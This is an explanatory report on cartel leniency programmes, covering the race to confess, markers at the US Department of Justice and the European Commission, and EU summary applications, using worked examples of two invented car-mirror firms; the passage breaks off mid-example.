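# Leniency Markers and the Race to Confess to Several Authorities

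## Why one cartel can be punished, and confessed to, in many places

A cartel is an agreement between competing companies to stop competing, usually by fixing prices, sharing out customers or territories, limiting output, or rigging bids for contracts. Competition authorities regard it as the most serious breach of the laws they enforce. Because cartels are secret, most of these authorities offer leniency, which spares a cartel member some or all of the punishment if it confesses and helps to prove the case. Full immunity normally goes only to the first company to confess. But each authority decides for itself who came first. A cartel that sold its products in thirty countries may face thirty authorities, and a member can be first to confess to one of them but not to another.

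*Directive (EU) 2019/1* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2019) defines a cartel broadly, as an agreement or "concerted practice" (coordination that falls short of an agreement) between two or more competitors that aims to influence how they compete. A cartel is secret if its members partly or wholly conceal its existence.

### Why authorities need a confession

Cartel members generally know that they are breaking the law, and they try to hide it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that compares their policies, added in *Challenges and Co-Ordination of Leniency Programmes* (2018) that collusion can arise in thousands of industries, far more than any authority can watch at once. Victims often don't help expose cartels either. A manufacturer that buys an overpriced chemical may pass the cost on to its customers,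 and the shoppers who end up paying may never have heard of the chemical, so nobody complains. Statistical screening of prices can raise suspicion but falls far short of legal proof.

An insider can supply both. In a 2017 OECD survey, authorities in countries such as Canada, Chile, Germany, Korea and New Zealand traced roughly half of their cartel cases to leniency applications, and the EU traced 80%. In a law firm's *Global antitrust enforcement report* (2026), leniency applicants account for only 11% of the enforcement actions of 2025. That figure is hard to compare with the OECD's because the law firm also tracks other kinds of competition case, such as a dominant company's abuse of its position, where there is no cartel to confess to, and it could not establish how 29% of the actions began.

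### The race to confess

In an invented example, two firms, A and B, have been fixing prices together. Each expects another €20 million of profit if the cartel continues, and each faces a €100 million fine if an authority proves the case. Without a confession, the authority has a one-in-ten chance of proving it, so the expected fine is €10 million. Continuing the cartel is therefore worth a net €10 million to each firm.

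With no leniency on offer, a confession would simply cost a firm €100 million, and neither would consider it. Now suppose that the authority offers immunity to the first confessor and nothing to the second. If both firms run to the authority on the same day, each has an even chance of arriving first, and so an expected fine of €50 million. Firm A's results, in millions of euros, look like this:

| | B stays silent | B confesses |
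|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | +10 | −100 |
| **A confesses** | 0 | −50 |

A would stay silent if it were certain that B would too, but it cannot be certain. Suppose A puts the probability that B will confess at *q*. Silence is then worth 10(1 − *q*) − 100*q* to A, and confession is worth −50*q*, so confession is the better choice once *q* exceeds 1/6. B can make the same calculation about A, and each firm's worry that the other will confess gives the other more reason to worry.

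If the chance of detection rises to three in ten, the expected fine is €30 million. That is more than the profit, so each company can expect to lose €10 million if both stay silent. Whatever B does, A does better by confessing, and the same is true for B, even though both would lose less if they both stayed silent. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the OECD uses the same term for the situation a working leniency programme creates. Strictly, the term fits only where the expected fine is greater than the profit from continuing the cartel. This helps to explain why the OECD lists a high risk of detection and significant sanctions among the conditions for a successful programme. It also lists rules that companies can understand and predict.

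Restricting immunity to the first confessor gives firms a reason to confess early. If the authority pardoned everyone who confessed, A could wait until it heard that B had confessed, then do the same the next morning at no cost. Under the first-only rule, that delay costs A €100 million.

After the US Department of Justice revised its leniency programme in 1993, its discoveries of cartels first rose and then fell sharply, according to a 2007 study by Miller that the OECD cites. One would expect that pattern if the programme exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones, although nobody can count the cartels that stayed hidden.

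### Immunity, reductions and tips from employees

Immunity fully releases a company from an authority's own penalty, while a reduction lowers that penalty. "Leniency" here covers both, although in some countries "leniency" or "amnesty" means full immunity. With either one, customers can still sue the company for compensation.

In EU member states, a national competition authority (NCA) may give immunity only to the first company to supply enough evidence either for a targeted inspection or to prove the infringement. The authority must not already hold such evidence, and a company that coerced others into the cartel cannot get immunity. Later applicants can still have their fines reduced if their evidence adds significantly to what the authority has. All applicants must leave the cartel, cooperate until the case ends, and not destroy evidence.

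Reductions typically run from 10% to 50% of the fine, according to the International Chamber of Commerce, or ICC (2022), whose leniency manual for companies covers more than forty jurisdictions. In many of these, the first company to bring new evidence after the immunity applicant gets 30–50% off, the next gets 20–30%, and the rest get at most 20%. The difference between first and second place can be large. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union required member states to set the maximum fine at no less than 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, so a company with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined €100 million. With a 30% reduction it would still pay €70 million, and with immunity it would pay nothing.

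A company's confession also differs from an employee's tip to an authority, which does not put the employer in line for leniency. Since 2017 the European Commission, the EU's executive and central competition enforcer, has run an online tool that lets people send such tips anonymously and answer follow-up questions. The law firm's 2025 figures list whistleblowers separately from leniency applicants, at 3% of actions.

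A tip can even damage the company's chances of immunity. If it gives an NCA enough for an inspection, the company can no longer qualify by the easier route and has to meet the harder test of proving the infringement. So a cartel member has to worry about its own staff as well as its rivals. Some countries also let individuals who took part in a cartel apply for leniency in their own names.

### Many authorities, one cartel

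Suppose the makers of a car part meet in Singapore and agree on prices for the United States, the EU and Japan. Buyers in all three places overpay. Each jurisdiction can treat the agreement as a breach of its own law, because each claims the right to punish conduct abroad that affects its home market. Lawyers call this the effects doctrine. The United States led the way in applying it, and others have followed. The companies' home government may have little wish to act on everyone's behalf, since a cartel of exporters mostly harms foreigners.

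No world authority exists to take over such a case. Governments have made tentative moves towards a multinational regime, including through the World Trade Organization, but have never created one. The only universal instrument on competition, a set of United Nations principles, has weak legal effect.

Meanwhile, the number of competition authorities grew from fewer than 20 in 1990 to 120 by 2013, according to Capobianco, Davies and Ennis (2014) in *Implication of Globalisation for Competition Policy*. They also found that enforcement activity against cross-border mergers and cartels had risen by 250% to 466% since the 1990s. The car-part example is close to a real case. During the 2010s, authorities in many jurisdictions pursued a group of auto-parts cartels and imposed fines totalling several billion dollars.

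Punishment is still uneven across jurisdictions. Competition fines of all kinds totaled $7.7 billion in 2025, according to the *Global antitrust enforcement report*, and the European Commission imposed $4.5 billion of that. South Korea, China, Japan and Brazil each imposed between $59 million and $172 million. A company that confesses only in Brussels may therefore remove its largest risk but still be exposed to large fines in several other places.

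Leniency programmes are independent of one another, so confessing in one jurisdiction gives no protection in another. The ICC warns applicants that they may win immunity in one country and be fined in another. Each authority keeps its own queue, in which it ranks those who confess to the same cartel. Many authorities will grant a marker, a dated place in the queue that holds while the company gathers its evidence, but a marker from one authority does not hold a place with any other. One company can therefore be first in one queue while a rival is first in another.

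### Shared powers in the European Union

Inside the EU the overlap is deliberate. Article 101 (formerly Article 81) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) bans agreements that restrict competition and may affect trade between member states. *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003) gave every NCA the power to apply this ban and fine companies that break it. The European Commission has the same power. The Commission and the NCAs form the European Competition Network (ECN), through which they tell one another about their cases and divide up the work. The European Commission's *Template pursuant to Section 3 (a) of the ICN Framework* (2026) still describes this as a system of "parallel enforcement powers".

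The European Commission, in its *Commission Notice on cooperation within the Network of Competition Authorities* (2004), explained how the network decides who takes a case. A case may go to one NCA, to several acting in parallel, or to the Commission. The main question is which authority is "well placed". To qualify, an authority must meet three conditions:

- The cartel has a substantial effect in its territory, or operates or originates there.
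- It can bring the whole infringement to an end and punish it adequately.
- It can gather the evidence, with help from other authorities if necessary.

If companies from one member state fix prices on goods they sell mainly in that state, that state's NCA is the natural choice to handle the case. If two companies agree to stay out of each other's home countries, the two NCAs may each run a case. When a cartel affects competition in more than three member states, the Commission is particularly well placed to act.

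These are guidelines for dividing work, and they give a company no right to have a particular authority handle its case. The authority that starts a case usually keeps it. If the case has to move, the network tries to reallocate it within two months. An NCA that learns that another authority is investigating the same cartel may suspend its own proceedings but does not have to.

Only the Commission can stop the other authorities from pursuing a case. When it formally opens its own proceedings, the NCAs lose their power to apply Article 101 to the same agreement, by the same companies, in the same markets. Receiving a complaint is not enough to trigger this. The Commission has said that, once the two months are over, it will in principle step in only in certain situations, for instance where NCAs are heading for conflicting decisions, where one of them is unduly slow, or where the NCAs concerned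 do not object.

A company about to confess has to decide where to apply before anyone has settled which authority will take the case. According to the Commission's notice, an application to one authority does not count as an application to any other, because the EU has no fully harmonised leniency system. The Commission advises companies to apply to every authority that might be well placed to take the case, and to consider doing so simultaneously. If a company confesses only to the Commission, a rival confesses to the Spanish authority, and the Commission then leaves the case to Spain, the rival will be first in line for leniency from the authority handling the case.

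The rules may change. The Commission consulted on a *Revision of Regulation 1/2003* between July and October 2025 and held a workshop on the options that December. According to MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025), the Commission planned to propose a new text in the third quarter of 2026 and expected member states to agree on it in 2027 at the earliest.

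### How many queues there are

The US Department of Justice adopted the first leniency programme in 1978. The EU followed in 1996, and the British and German authorities in 2000. The OECD has encouraged the spread of these programmes, most recently in a 2019 recommendation that asks its members, and other countries that have signed up to it, to run effective ones.

Almost every competition authority for which there are good data now has a leniency programme. *A Decade of OECD Competition Trends, Data and Insights* reports programmes in 61 of the 66 jurisdictions in the OECD's database. Ten of those jurisdictions introduced theirs during the decade, including Malta and the Dominican Republic in 2021 and Ireland in 2023, even though applications fell for much of that time. The true total may well be higher than 61, since 120 competition authorities existed by 2013 and the database covers only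 about half that many jurisdictions.

A similar problem could arise if governments agreed a treaty to limit the development of advanced AI, and a company that broke it could confess both to national regulators and to an international body. Would confessing to one hold the company's place in the queue at the other? If not, would the second queue lead to more confessions or deter companies from confessing?

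## Markers: how a confessor holds its place in the queue

A company that discovers its employees have taken part in a cartel rarely has the proof ready. Suppose the head lawyer of firm A, which makes car mirrors, reads old emails in which a sales manager agrees bids with a competitor, firm B. She doesn't know how long this went on, which customers overpaid or who else took part, and finding out will take weeks of interviews and document searches. B may confess first if she waits until she has finished, but if she goes to an authority right away, she has too little evidence to qualify for immunity.

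A marker solves her problem by dating A's place in the queue from that Monday. A keeps that place if it perfects the marker, which means supplying the evidence the authority needs within a limited time. Until it does, A has no immunity, only an assurance that B cannot overtake it.

### Inquiries, applications and ranks

A company can consult an authority without taking a place in its queue, but a rival can apply in the meantime. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) on Leniency* (2022), a company's lawyer may ask the Commission's leniency officer on a "no-names" basis whether the conduct is likely to count as a secret cartel, without revealing the sector or the participants.

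The lawyer can also ask whether immunity is still available for a given cartel. She must name the product, though not the client, and promise that the client will apply immediately for immunity or a marker if the answer is yes. *The European Commission's cartel enforcement policy and practice*, by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, warns lawyers that the question may expose a cartel the Commission had never heard of. In an industry with four producers, naming a product such as car mirrors also reveals a good deal about who may be involved.

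In a "hypothetical application", the company lists its evidence in detail and states the cartel's sector, geographic scope and estimated duration, but does not name itself or the other members. If the Commission considers the listed evidence sufficient, the company must hand all of it over, and receives immunity if the evidence matches the list. This suits a company that has evidence but doubts whether it is good enough, while a marker suits one that is willing to give its name but has little evidence yet.

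A full application contains the statement and evidence that an authority needs to grant immunity. If A's lawyer had found a complete set of meeting notes on the Monday, she could have filed a full application straight away and skipped the marker.

When companies compete for reduced fines, the Commission instead ranks them by when they provide evidence that adds significantly to what it already has. B might apply on Tuesday with thin evidence and rank behind a third firm that brings meeting notes on Thursday. The first company in this ranking qualifies for a reduction of 30–50%. In decisions under the Commission's 2006 fining guidelines up to September 2022, 74% of such companies received at least 40%.

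### Applying to the US Department of Justice

The Antitrust Division of the US Department of Justice prosecutes cartels as crimes. Its leniency policy offers only immunity, which is a promise not to bring criminal charges. The policy covers price fixing, bid rigging and market sharing.

A's lawyer starts by emailing the Division or leaving a voicemail. What she must then disclose is set out in the US Department of Justice's *7-3.000*, the chapter on criminal antitrust enforcement in the Justice Manual, the handbook for federal prosecutors. She has to:

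- report that A has found some information or evidence indicating that it committed a criminal antitrust violation, and describe the general nature of the conduct;
- identify the industry, product or service specifically enough for the Division to check whether leniency is still available, and to protect A's place;
- name A as her client.

A few incriminating emails should be enough to meet this low standard, but the requirement to name the client rules out an anonymous marker.

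If the Division finds that a marker is available and A qualifies, it tells her so. While A holds the marker, nobody else can obtain one for the same conspiracy. The manual sets no standard period for perfecting a marker. The law firm WilmerHale puts the usual first period at 30 to 45 days, but adds that the process often takes many months, especially when a company reports before it has investigated. Extensions must therefore be common.

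During this time A's lawyers produce documents and make witnesses available for interview. If they conclude that there was no violation, A can hand the marker back. If they provide enough information, the Division treats the marker as perfected and issues a conditional leniency letter, a first grant of leniency that A keeps by cooperating against the other members and showing that it meets the remaining conditions. The final letter normally comes only after the Division completes its investigation and any prosecutions.

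A can lose its chance of leniency at several points. Its marker may lapse before it has gathered enough evidence. The Division may discover that A organised the cartel, which disqualifies it. Even after receiving the conditional letter, A may fail to meet its conditions.

The date of the marker also determines which rules apply. According to the US Department of Justice's *Leniency Policy* page, the Division reviews an application under the version of the policy in effect when the applicant received its marker. A policy change made after A received its marker would not apply to A's application.

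### Before and after an investigation begins

The Division has two kinds of corporate leniency. Type A is for a company that reports before the Division has begun an investigation or received information about the cartel from any other source. An earlier tip from an employee or complaint from a customer is enough to rule out Type A. Since the test applies when the company reports, a tip that arrives the day after its lawyer calls the Division should not disqualify it.

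Type B is for a company that applies too late for Type A. The company must be the first to qualify, and the Division must not yet have evidence likely to produce a lasting conviction of that company. The Division alone decides whether its evidence meets that standard. It must also conclude that leniency would not be unfair to others, given the nature of the offence, the company's role in it, the company's criminal record and when it applied. Type A automatically protects current staff who cooperate, but Type B protects them only at the Division's discretion.

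The remaining conditions are much the same for both. The company itself must confess, and isolated admissions by individual employees do not count. It must cooperate throughout, use its best efforts to compensate victims and repair the harm, and improve its compliance programme. It must not have coerced anyone into the cartel, and it must clearly not have been the leader or originator. The Commission, by contrast, excludes a company for its role in the cartel only if it coerced others, and as of October 2022 it had never found an immunity applicant ineligible on that ground.

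### Changes to the US policy from 2022 to 2026

The Department revised its 1993 policy in April 2022 and moved the text into the Justice Manual. Price and Burnham (2022), in *Antitrust Division Updates Enhancing Accessibility*, explained the move as a way to make the policy easier to find and to show that the changes were meant to last. The Division kept its answers to frequently asked questions on its own website because it expected to revise them more often. The 2022 version included nearly 50 new questions and answers, according to a commentary on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' briefings.

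The most consequential change was that, to qualify for either type of leniency, a company must now report the cartel promptly upon discovering it. According to WilmerHale, a company discovers a cartel when its "authoritative representative" for legal matters does. In A's case, the time for reporting would start when the head lawyer read the emails, even if the sales manager had known about the cartel for ten years.

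Under this duty, a company may forfeit its immunity by waiting, even if it is still the first to confess. Under a pure first-only rule, a company that found a cartel could sit on the discovery for a year, keep the profits, and confess only when it began to worry, without losing anything as long as no rival came forward. According to WilmerHale, the Division's guidance suggests that the duty was meant to make companies report as soon as they can to obtain a marker, rather than wait to see whether the conduct comes to light some other way.

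The rule could also deter some companies from confessing. A company that has delayed for six months has less to gain from confessing, since the Division may turn it away for being late. If its lawyers think that likely, they may advise it to stay silent, and the Division would lose a witness. How often this happens depends on how strictly prosecutors interpret "promptly", which is hard for an outsider to predict.

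In March 2024 the Department made a narrower change, for companies buying other companies. Suppose a buyer finds the emails while examining A's books before a takeover. The buyer can now benefit from a presumption that prosecutors will decline to charge it, provided that the parties to the deal meet all the requirements of the leniency policy, disclose the conduct before the deal closes, and agree with the Division to delay the deal. They can delay it either by suspending the merger review until the Division issues a conditional letter or the marker lapses, or by promising not to close for a specified period.

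This is less generous than the safe harbour the Department announced for corporate crime in general in October 2023, which gave buyers six months after closing to report. WilmerHale found it hard to see who would use the antitrust version. Before the deal closes, a buyer has no criminal liability for the target's cartel, so it could insist that the target apply for leniency itself. Waiting for the marker process could also delay a takeover by months. The firm did not think the change prevented a buyer from seeking ordinary leniency for something it discovered after closing.

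WilmerHale also advised that if the two merging companies were in the cartel together, the one that discovers the conduct will probably be safest reporting it without telling the other, since they may have to race each other for the marker.

In September 2025, Omeed Assefi, then a senior official in the Department, said he expected "material changes to the leniency program" by the end of his tenure (Wilts 2025, *US DOJ official eyes changes to antitrust leniency program*). In March 2026 the Department issued a single policy for companies that report their own crimes, replacing its divisions' separate policies. According to two law firm briefings, A&O Shearman's *U.S. DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy* and Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, antitrust is the only exception, and the Antitrust Division keeps its own leniency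 policy.

A week before that policy appeared, Daniel Glad, the official in charge of the Division's criminal cases, told cartel lawyers that the basic premise of leniency "has not changed" (*Acting Deputy Assistant Attorney General Daniel Glad Delivers Keynote*). Leniency still goes to the first company that reports and meets the requirements. But he thought the race had become faster because the Division now pays rewards to individual whistleblowers, and he warned companies against spending weeks deliberating and months in committee meetings.

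Assefi's tenure ended without any sign of the changes he had predicted. He was acting head of the Division when he said goodbye to colleagues on 26 June 2026, according to Vasant (2026), in *Assefi departs US DOJ, thanks staff in farewell note*. Rajan (2026) reported for Reuters that the Attorney General had signed a memo earlier that month letting Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward exercise the powers of the post. The message to companies stayed the same under the new leadership. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), published in November, reports that Glad spoke again in the third quarter and urged companies that uncover possible misconduct to seek a marker before finishing an internal investigation. A company considering a confession in late 2026 should expect the 2022 rules, with the 2024 addition for buyers. If it fears a revision, it has another reason to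 ask for a marker soon, because the marker preserves the rules in force at the time.

### Applying to the European Commission

The European Commission ran its leniency programme for ten years without markers. It introduced them in its 2006 Leniency Notice, which still governs the programme according to the Commission's *Leniency* page.

Unlike the Americans, the Commission made its marker discretionary. The European Union explained why in its submission on the OECD's *Use of Markers in Leniency Programs* (2014): the public benefits when companies race to provide evidence, but gains little from a race "to simply get a place in the queue". A company must therefore justify its request. It would have a good reason if new managers learned of a cartel when they took up their posts, or if an employee reported one after compliance training.

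This argument has some merit, but a company that fears the Commission will refuse it a marker may wait until its application is complete, which delays the discovery of the cartel. In the introduction to their column in *Cartel Leniency & Immunity*, Bretz and Long (2016) say markers are meant to give companies some predictability and encourage earlier applications. A discretionary marker serves both aims less well. By 2022 the Commission said its standard policy was to grant markers to companies that met the conditions, though it formally kept its discretion.

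To get a marker, A's lawyer must supply more than she would in Washington. Besides A's name and address, the Commission asks for:

- the other parties to the cartel;
- the products and territories affected;
- the estimated duration and the nature of the conduct;
- any leniency applications that A has made or plans to make to other authorities;
- the reason why A needs a marker.

The Commission uses this information to check that the conduct is a secret cartel affecting the EU, that immunity is still available, and that the Commission is likely to be better placed than an NCA to take the case. The European Union's submission describes the list as the minimum standard. A's lawyer, who has only a few emails, may struggle to estimate how long the cartel lasted, and so could get an American marker some days before a European one.

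Once satisfied, the Commission typically grants the marker within a couple of hours, in a letter signed by its director for cartels. The marker is valid from that moment. At a first meeting, usually held orally, A has to explain what it has done to investigate, what it plans to do next, and how long each step will take. In 2014 the Commission generally allowed no more than three weeks. By 2022 it generally allowed one month, and sometimes longer for international cartels involving many jurisdictions. It may extend the period if A can show progress.

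The Commission keeps the time short partly because it wants to inspect the other members' offices before they destroy evidence. For the same reason, A must keep its application secret from them. The Commission may relax the duty to leave the cartel, letting A attend some meetings or take some calls if stopping would make the others suspicious.

If A supplies the evidence in time, the Commission treats it as having arrived on the day it granted the marker.

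Only a company seeking immunity can get a Commission marker. The European Union's submission explained that revealing an unknown cartel justifies a marker, and that this justification no longer applies once the Commission is investigating. During and after inspections, several companies often apply for reduced fines within a short time. Without markers, they have to compete on the quality of their evidence as well as on speed.

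Most applicants now file through eLeniency, an online system that the Commission introduced in 2019. A's lawyer types the confession directly onto the Commission's server, where nobody can copy or print it, and no trace remains on her computer after she submits it. These precautions matter because A's customers may sue for damages, and a written confession in A's own files would help their case. According to the European Commission, statements typed into eLeniency have the same protection from disclosure in civil litigation as the oral statements that companies used to make in person. Uploading emails and other documents from the time of the cartel does not protect them from disclosure.

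### What national authorities in the EU must offer

When a company confesses to a national competition authority (NCA), national law governs its marker, but Article 21 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), known as the ECN+ Directive, sets a minimum. Every member state must allow NCAs to grant a marker on request to a company seeking immunity. The NCA decides case by case how long the marker lasts and must have discretion to refuse one.

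The company gives the NCA much the same information as it would give the Commission, but only "where available", which helps if its lawyer has only a handful of emails. It also explains the basis for the concern that led to the request. It can write in an official language of the member state or in another EU language agreed with the NCA. If the company provides the evidence within the period, the NCA must treat it as submitted at the time of the original request. This is slightly more favourable than the Commission's practice of counting from the moment it grants the marker.

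Member states may also offer markers to companies that seek only a reduced fine. Article 21 does not specify, among other things, how long a marker should last or what counts as a good reason to refuse one. An applicant could get two weeks from one NCA and two months from another on the same facts.

| | US Department of Justice | European Commission | NCAs under Article 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may ask** | A company or an individual, if nobody else has a marker for the same conspiracy | A company seeking immunity, if immunity is still available | A company seeking immunity; member states may add markers for reduced fines |
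| **Discretion** | No general discretion stated; the Division checks availability and whether the applicant qualifies | Discretionary, but routine if the company meets the conditions | The NCA must have discretion |
| **Disclosure** | Client's name, general nature of the conduct, and the industry, product or service | Also the other members, territories, duration, other applications and a reason for the request | Similar to the Commission's list, where available, with the basis for the company's concern |
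| **Duration** | No fixed period; usually 30–45 days at first | Generally one month; extensions possible | Case by case |
| **Scope** | One conspiracy | The cartel as the applicant describes it, subject to reassessment | No separate rule on scope |

### When the description is too narrow

The lawyer has to describe the cartel when she knows least about it. Suppose A's marker covers door mirrors, and three weeks later her team finds that the same sales managers also fixed the prices of rear-view cameras. If nobody else has come forward about cameras, A can report them too. But B may have learned that it was too late for mirrors and obtained a marker for cameras the week before.

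In the United States, the outcome depends on how many conspiracies there were. The Division gives one marker per conspiracy, and a single conspiracy can cover several products. If the managers made one agreement covering both mirrors and cameras, A can argue that its marker included cameras from the start. If they made two separate agreements, B is first for cameras. Prosecutors may struggle to judge this in the third week, since most of what they know comes from A, which benefits from describing one agreement, and B, which benefits from describing two.

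B also has a reason to look for whatever A left out. Under a policy called Leniency Plus, a company that is too late for leniency in one cartel can get leniency for a second cartel by reporting it, along with lighter treatment for the first. A company that keeps quiet about the second cartel risks harsher treatment under a related policy, Penalty Plus. The US Department of Justice has a model leniency letter for applicants that it is already investigating over something else.

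The Commission starts from A's own description of the scope but reassesses it when granting conditional immunity, using the evidence A has supplied, so the immunity can be broader or narrower than the marker. The European Union's submission to the OECD does not settle whether A's evidence about cameras would also count from the date of the mirror marker. That evidence probably should not count from that date. Otherwise a company could file for one product and later claim a whole industry, and B could ask the leniency officer about cameras, hear that immunity was available, and then lose it to a company that had not yet mentioned them.

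Neither authority is likely to let A avoid the problem by asking for a marker for "car parts", because neither could tell from that description whether immunity was still available. Such a broad marker would also shut out companies that wanted to confess to unrelated cartels. A is better off describing everything its evidence supports and reporting each new product on the day it turns up.

### When a marker expires and a rival is waiting

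Suppose the Division gives A a 30-day marker on 1 March. B calls on 10 March and learns that no marker is available. On 31 March A's lawyers are still interviewing staff.

The Division can extend A's marker, and nothing in the Justice Manual entitles B to object. If the Division extended every marker on request, companies would feel no pressure to meet the deadline, but if it never did, they would wait to call until they had nearly finished their investigations, and the Division would hear about cartels later.

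If the Division lets A's marker lapse, B can ask for one, but neither B nor any other cartel member can now get the Type A leniency that A was offered. Type A is open only if the Division has received no information about the cartel from any other source, and it has already heard from A. That leaves Type B, which has a fairness test and does not guarantee protection for staff. The more evidence A handed over before it ran out of time, the closer the Division may be to convicting B without B's help, and at that point Type B is unavailable too.

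In Brussels, B can also file a full application for immunity while A's marker is still running, say on 10 March. If A perfects its marker on 28 March, A's evidence counts from 1 March and B is too late for immunity. B may then ask the Commission to treat its filing as an application for a reduced fine, or it may withdraw its evidence, though the Commission can still use its investigative powers to get the same information. If A misses the deadline, it loses the earlier date, and B's complete application should come first. The European Union's submission supports this reading: a company that provides too little information has to apply again, and another may qualify in the meantime.

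However, if A perfects its marker and receives conditional immunity but later breaks the conditions, the European Commission does not move B up the queue. As of October 2022, the Commission had withdrawn conditional immunity only once, from Deltafina, a member of an Italian raw tobacco cartel. Deltafina had told the other members about its application before the Commission could inspect them.

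## Summary applications in the European Union

Firm A's marker from the European Commission does not secure its place in the queue for leniency at the national competition authorities (NCAs), which may take on the car-mirror cartel if the Commission does not. Firm A could file a full application with every NCA that might take the case. For a cartel covering ten member states, that would mean submitting eleven sets of statements and evidence to the Commission and ten NCAs, most of which will never handle the case.

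A company that submits a full leniency application to the Commission can file summary applications with national competition authorities instead of preparing a full application for each. A summary application is a short description of the cartel, which the national authority dates and keeps on file while the Commission works from the full application. If the Commission takes the whole case, the company never has to complete the summary applications. If the Commission leaves the case to Spain, for example, the Spanish authority gives the company time to submit a full application, which is treated as filed on the date of the summary application.

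In *Competition* (2006), a set of questions and answers on the scheme, the European Commission likened a summary application to "an indefinite marker", because the applicant has no deadline for completing it until the national competition authority asks for more. But unlike a marker, which a company can use on its own, a summary application can be filed only as a backup to an application to the Commission.

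Failing to file a summary application can be expensive. The law firm Jones Day, in its *Antitrust Alert* (2012), gave the example of Henkel, which had immunity from the Commission in a washing-powder cartel but still received a fine at national level.

### From a model programme to a directive

In February 2005 Neelie Kroes, then the EU's competition commissioner, called for ideas for a "one-stop shop" for leniency. By the following year 19 of the 25 member states had their own programmes, and the differences between them raised concern that companies would be put off reporting cross-border cartels. A group led by the British and French authorities had been studying the same problem. In September 2006 the heads of the authorities in the European Competition Network (ECN) endorsed the group's solution, the ECN Model Leniency Programme. It introduced a standard form of the summary application,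 which a few member states were already using.

Summary applications fell well short of a one-stop shop, in which any one authority could decide on a leniency application for the whole EU. According to the European Commission, the network had discussed that option and found it unrealistic. The deciding authority would have had to assess information about every country concerned and check that no other authority already had enough evidence to start its own investigation. An authority planning an inspection would also want to question the applicant directly, which might be difficult if the company had dealt only with an authority elsewhere.

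These are good reasons not to let one authority decide for all the others, but weaker reasons not to let one filing date count everywhere, since an NCA could accept the date and still judge the evidence for itself. The network adopted neither approach. A has to file separately with each NCA, and its place in each queue depends on when it filed there.

The model was also voluntary. The heads of the authorities promised to do their best to follow it, but some had no power to change their leniency rules, and companies could not rely on it as law. The model did help leniency spread. By October 2009, 25 of the 27 member states had programmes, according to the European Commission (2009), and the network's own review concluded that its work had been a major reason. But NCAs with programmes did not have to run them as the model recommended, as the EU's Court of Justice later confirmed in a case brought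 by DHL Express.

Under the 2006 model, only companies seeking immunity could file summary applications. A company that came second in Brussels had no quick way to protect its place elsewhere, even though it might have been first in several national queues. The European Competition Network's revised *ECN Model Leniency Programme* (2012) opened summary applications to all applicants. The Dutch competition authority, now called ACM, listed this among the most important improvements and likened summary applications to a one-stop shop for the EU. France's Autorité de la concurrence, in *Revision of the Model Leniency Programme* (2012), added that companies could now use one standard template for any authority in the network.

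The 2012 change also gave companies that fail to get the Commission's marker a reason to file with the NCAs. If B learns that A already has the marker, it can apply to the Commission for a reduced fine and send summary applications to the NCAs the same day. B will be first at any NCA where A has not yet filed. A company that gets the Commission's marker therefore has to file nationally almost at once.

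Under the revised model, an NCA could still decide to act on a case and ask for a full application without waiting for the Commission. It could also request further information, and an applicant that failed to answer fully and quickly would lose its place. Article 22 of the ECN+ Directive, adopted in December 2018, made the model legally binding and restricted both powers. Member states must now ensure that their NCAs accept summary applications.

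### How Article 22 works

A company can file a summary application if it has applied to the Commission for immunity or a reduced fine, through a marker request or a full application, and that application covers more than three member states. Since a marker request is enough, A can file nationally on the day it approaches the Commission, long before it has assembled its evidence.

The threshold could make confessing to a smaller cartel more work than confessing to a larger one. If the mirror cartel covered four countries, A would need one full application and at most four summary applications. If it covered three, the Directive would give A no right to file summary applications, and A might need a separate marker from each NCA, each with its own deadline.

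The application briefly describes much the same facts as a request for a national marker: the parties, the products and territories, the length and nature of the cartel, and the company's other leniency applications. Unlike in a marker request, A has to indicate where the evidence is likely to be, which helps the network decide who should take the case, but does not have to explain what first made it suspicious. The application must also cover every item, whereas a marker request needs only the information available. A lawyer who has only three emails will therefore have to estimate the cartel's duration and correct the figure later.

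As with a national marker, A can use another EU language if the NCA agrees, and an NCA that generally accepts a language is treated as having agreed to it. Germany accepts English without prior agreement, but its authority may require A to provide a German translation without delay. A can also make its statement orally, or by another method that leaves no copy in its possession. If A asks, the NCA must give it a written receipt with the date and time, which could settle a dispute with a rival that filed the same day.

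The NCA then checks whether anyone else has already applied over the same cartel. If nobody has, and A's application is complete, the NCA must confirm both points to A. It does not yet decide whether A qualifies for immunity. If A hears nothing, it should suspect that its application is incomplete or that a rival applied first.

While the Commission is deciding whether to take the case, A deals mainly with the Commission, which also directs any further internal investigation. The NCAs can ask the Commission for updates, but they can ask A only for specific clarifications of the items in its summary application. The Directive's recitals call on the Commission to try to decide within a reasonable period but set no deadline, so a summary application could remain pending with an NCA for a long time.

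Once the Commission tells the NCAs that it will not pursue some or all of the case, they must let A submit full applications. Each NCA sets its own reasonable deadline. An NCA may demand a full application earlier only in exceptional circumstances, when this is strictly necessary to settle what the case covers or who should handle it. According to the recitals, this should happen very rarely. A may choose to submit a full application sooner.

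If A meets the deadline, its full application counts from the time of the summary application. This should protect A if a rival applies later or the NCA finds evidence itself. Suppose A files its summary application in March, and in June a customer's complaint gives the NCA enough evidence for an inspection. A company that first applied in July would have to meet the harder test of proving the infringement, but A's evidence would still be treated as submitted in March.

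A keeps the earlier date only if its summary application covers the same products, territories and duration as its application to the Commission, including any updates. A is responsible for keeping the two aligned, and the NCAs can check this through the network.

A drawback of filing widely is that each summary application adds an authority that may be able to read A's confession. An NCA may pass A's leniency statement to another NCA without A's consent if A has applied to both over the same infringement and can no longer withdraw what it gave to the receiving NCA.

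### An example with three national authorities

Suppose the cartel covered mirrors for new cars in Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, and replacement mirrors for garages in Italy, Spain and Poland only. On 2 March, A obtains a marker from the Commission covering both products in all five countries from 2019 to 2025. It files matching summary applications in Italy and Spain on 3 March, but cannot file the Polish application until a manager signs it on 10 March. On 6 March, B confesses to the Polish authority and provides enough evidence for an inspection.

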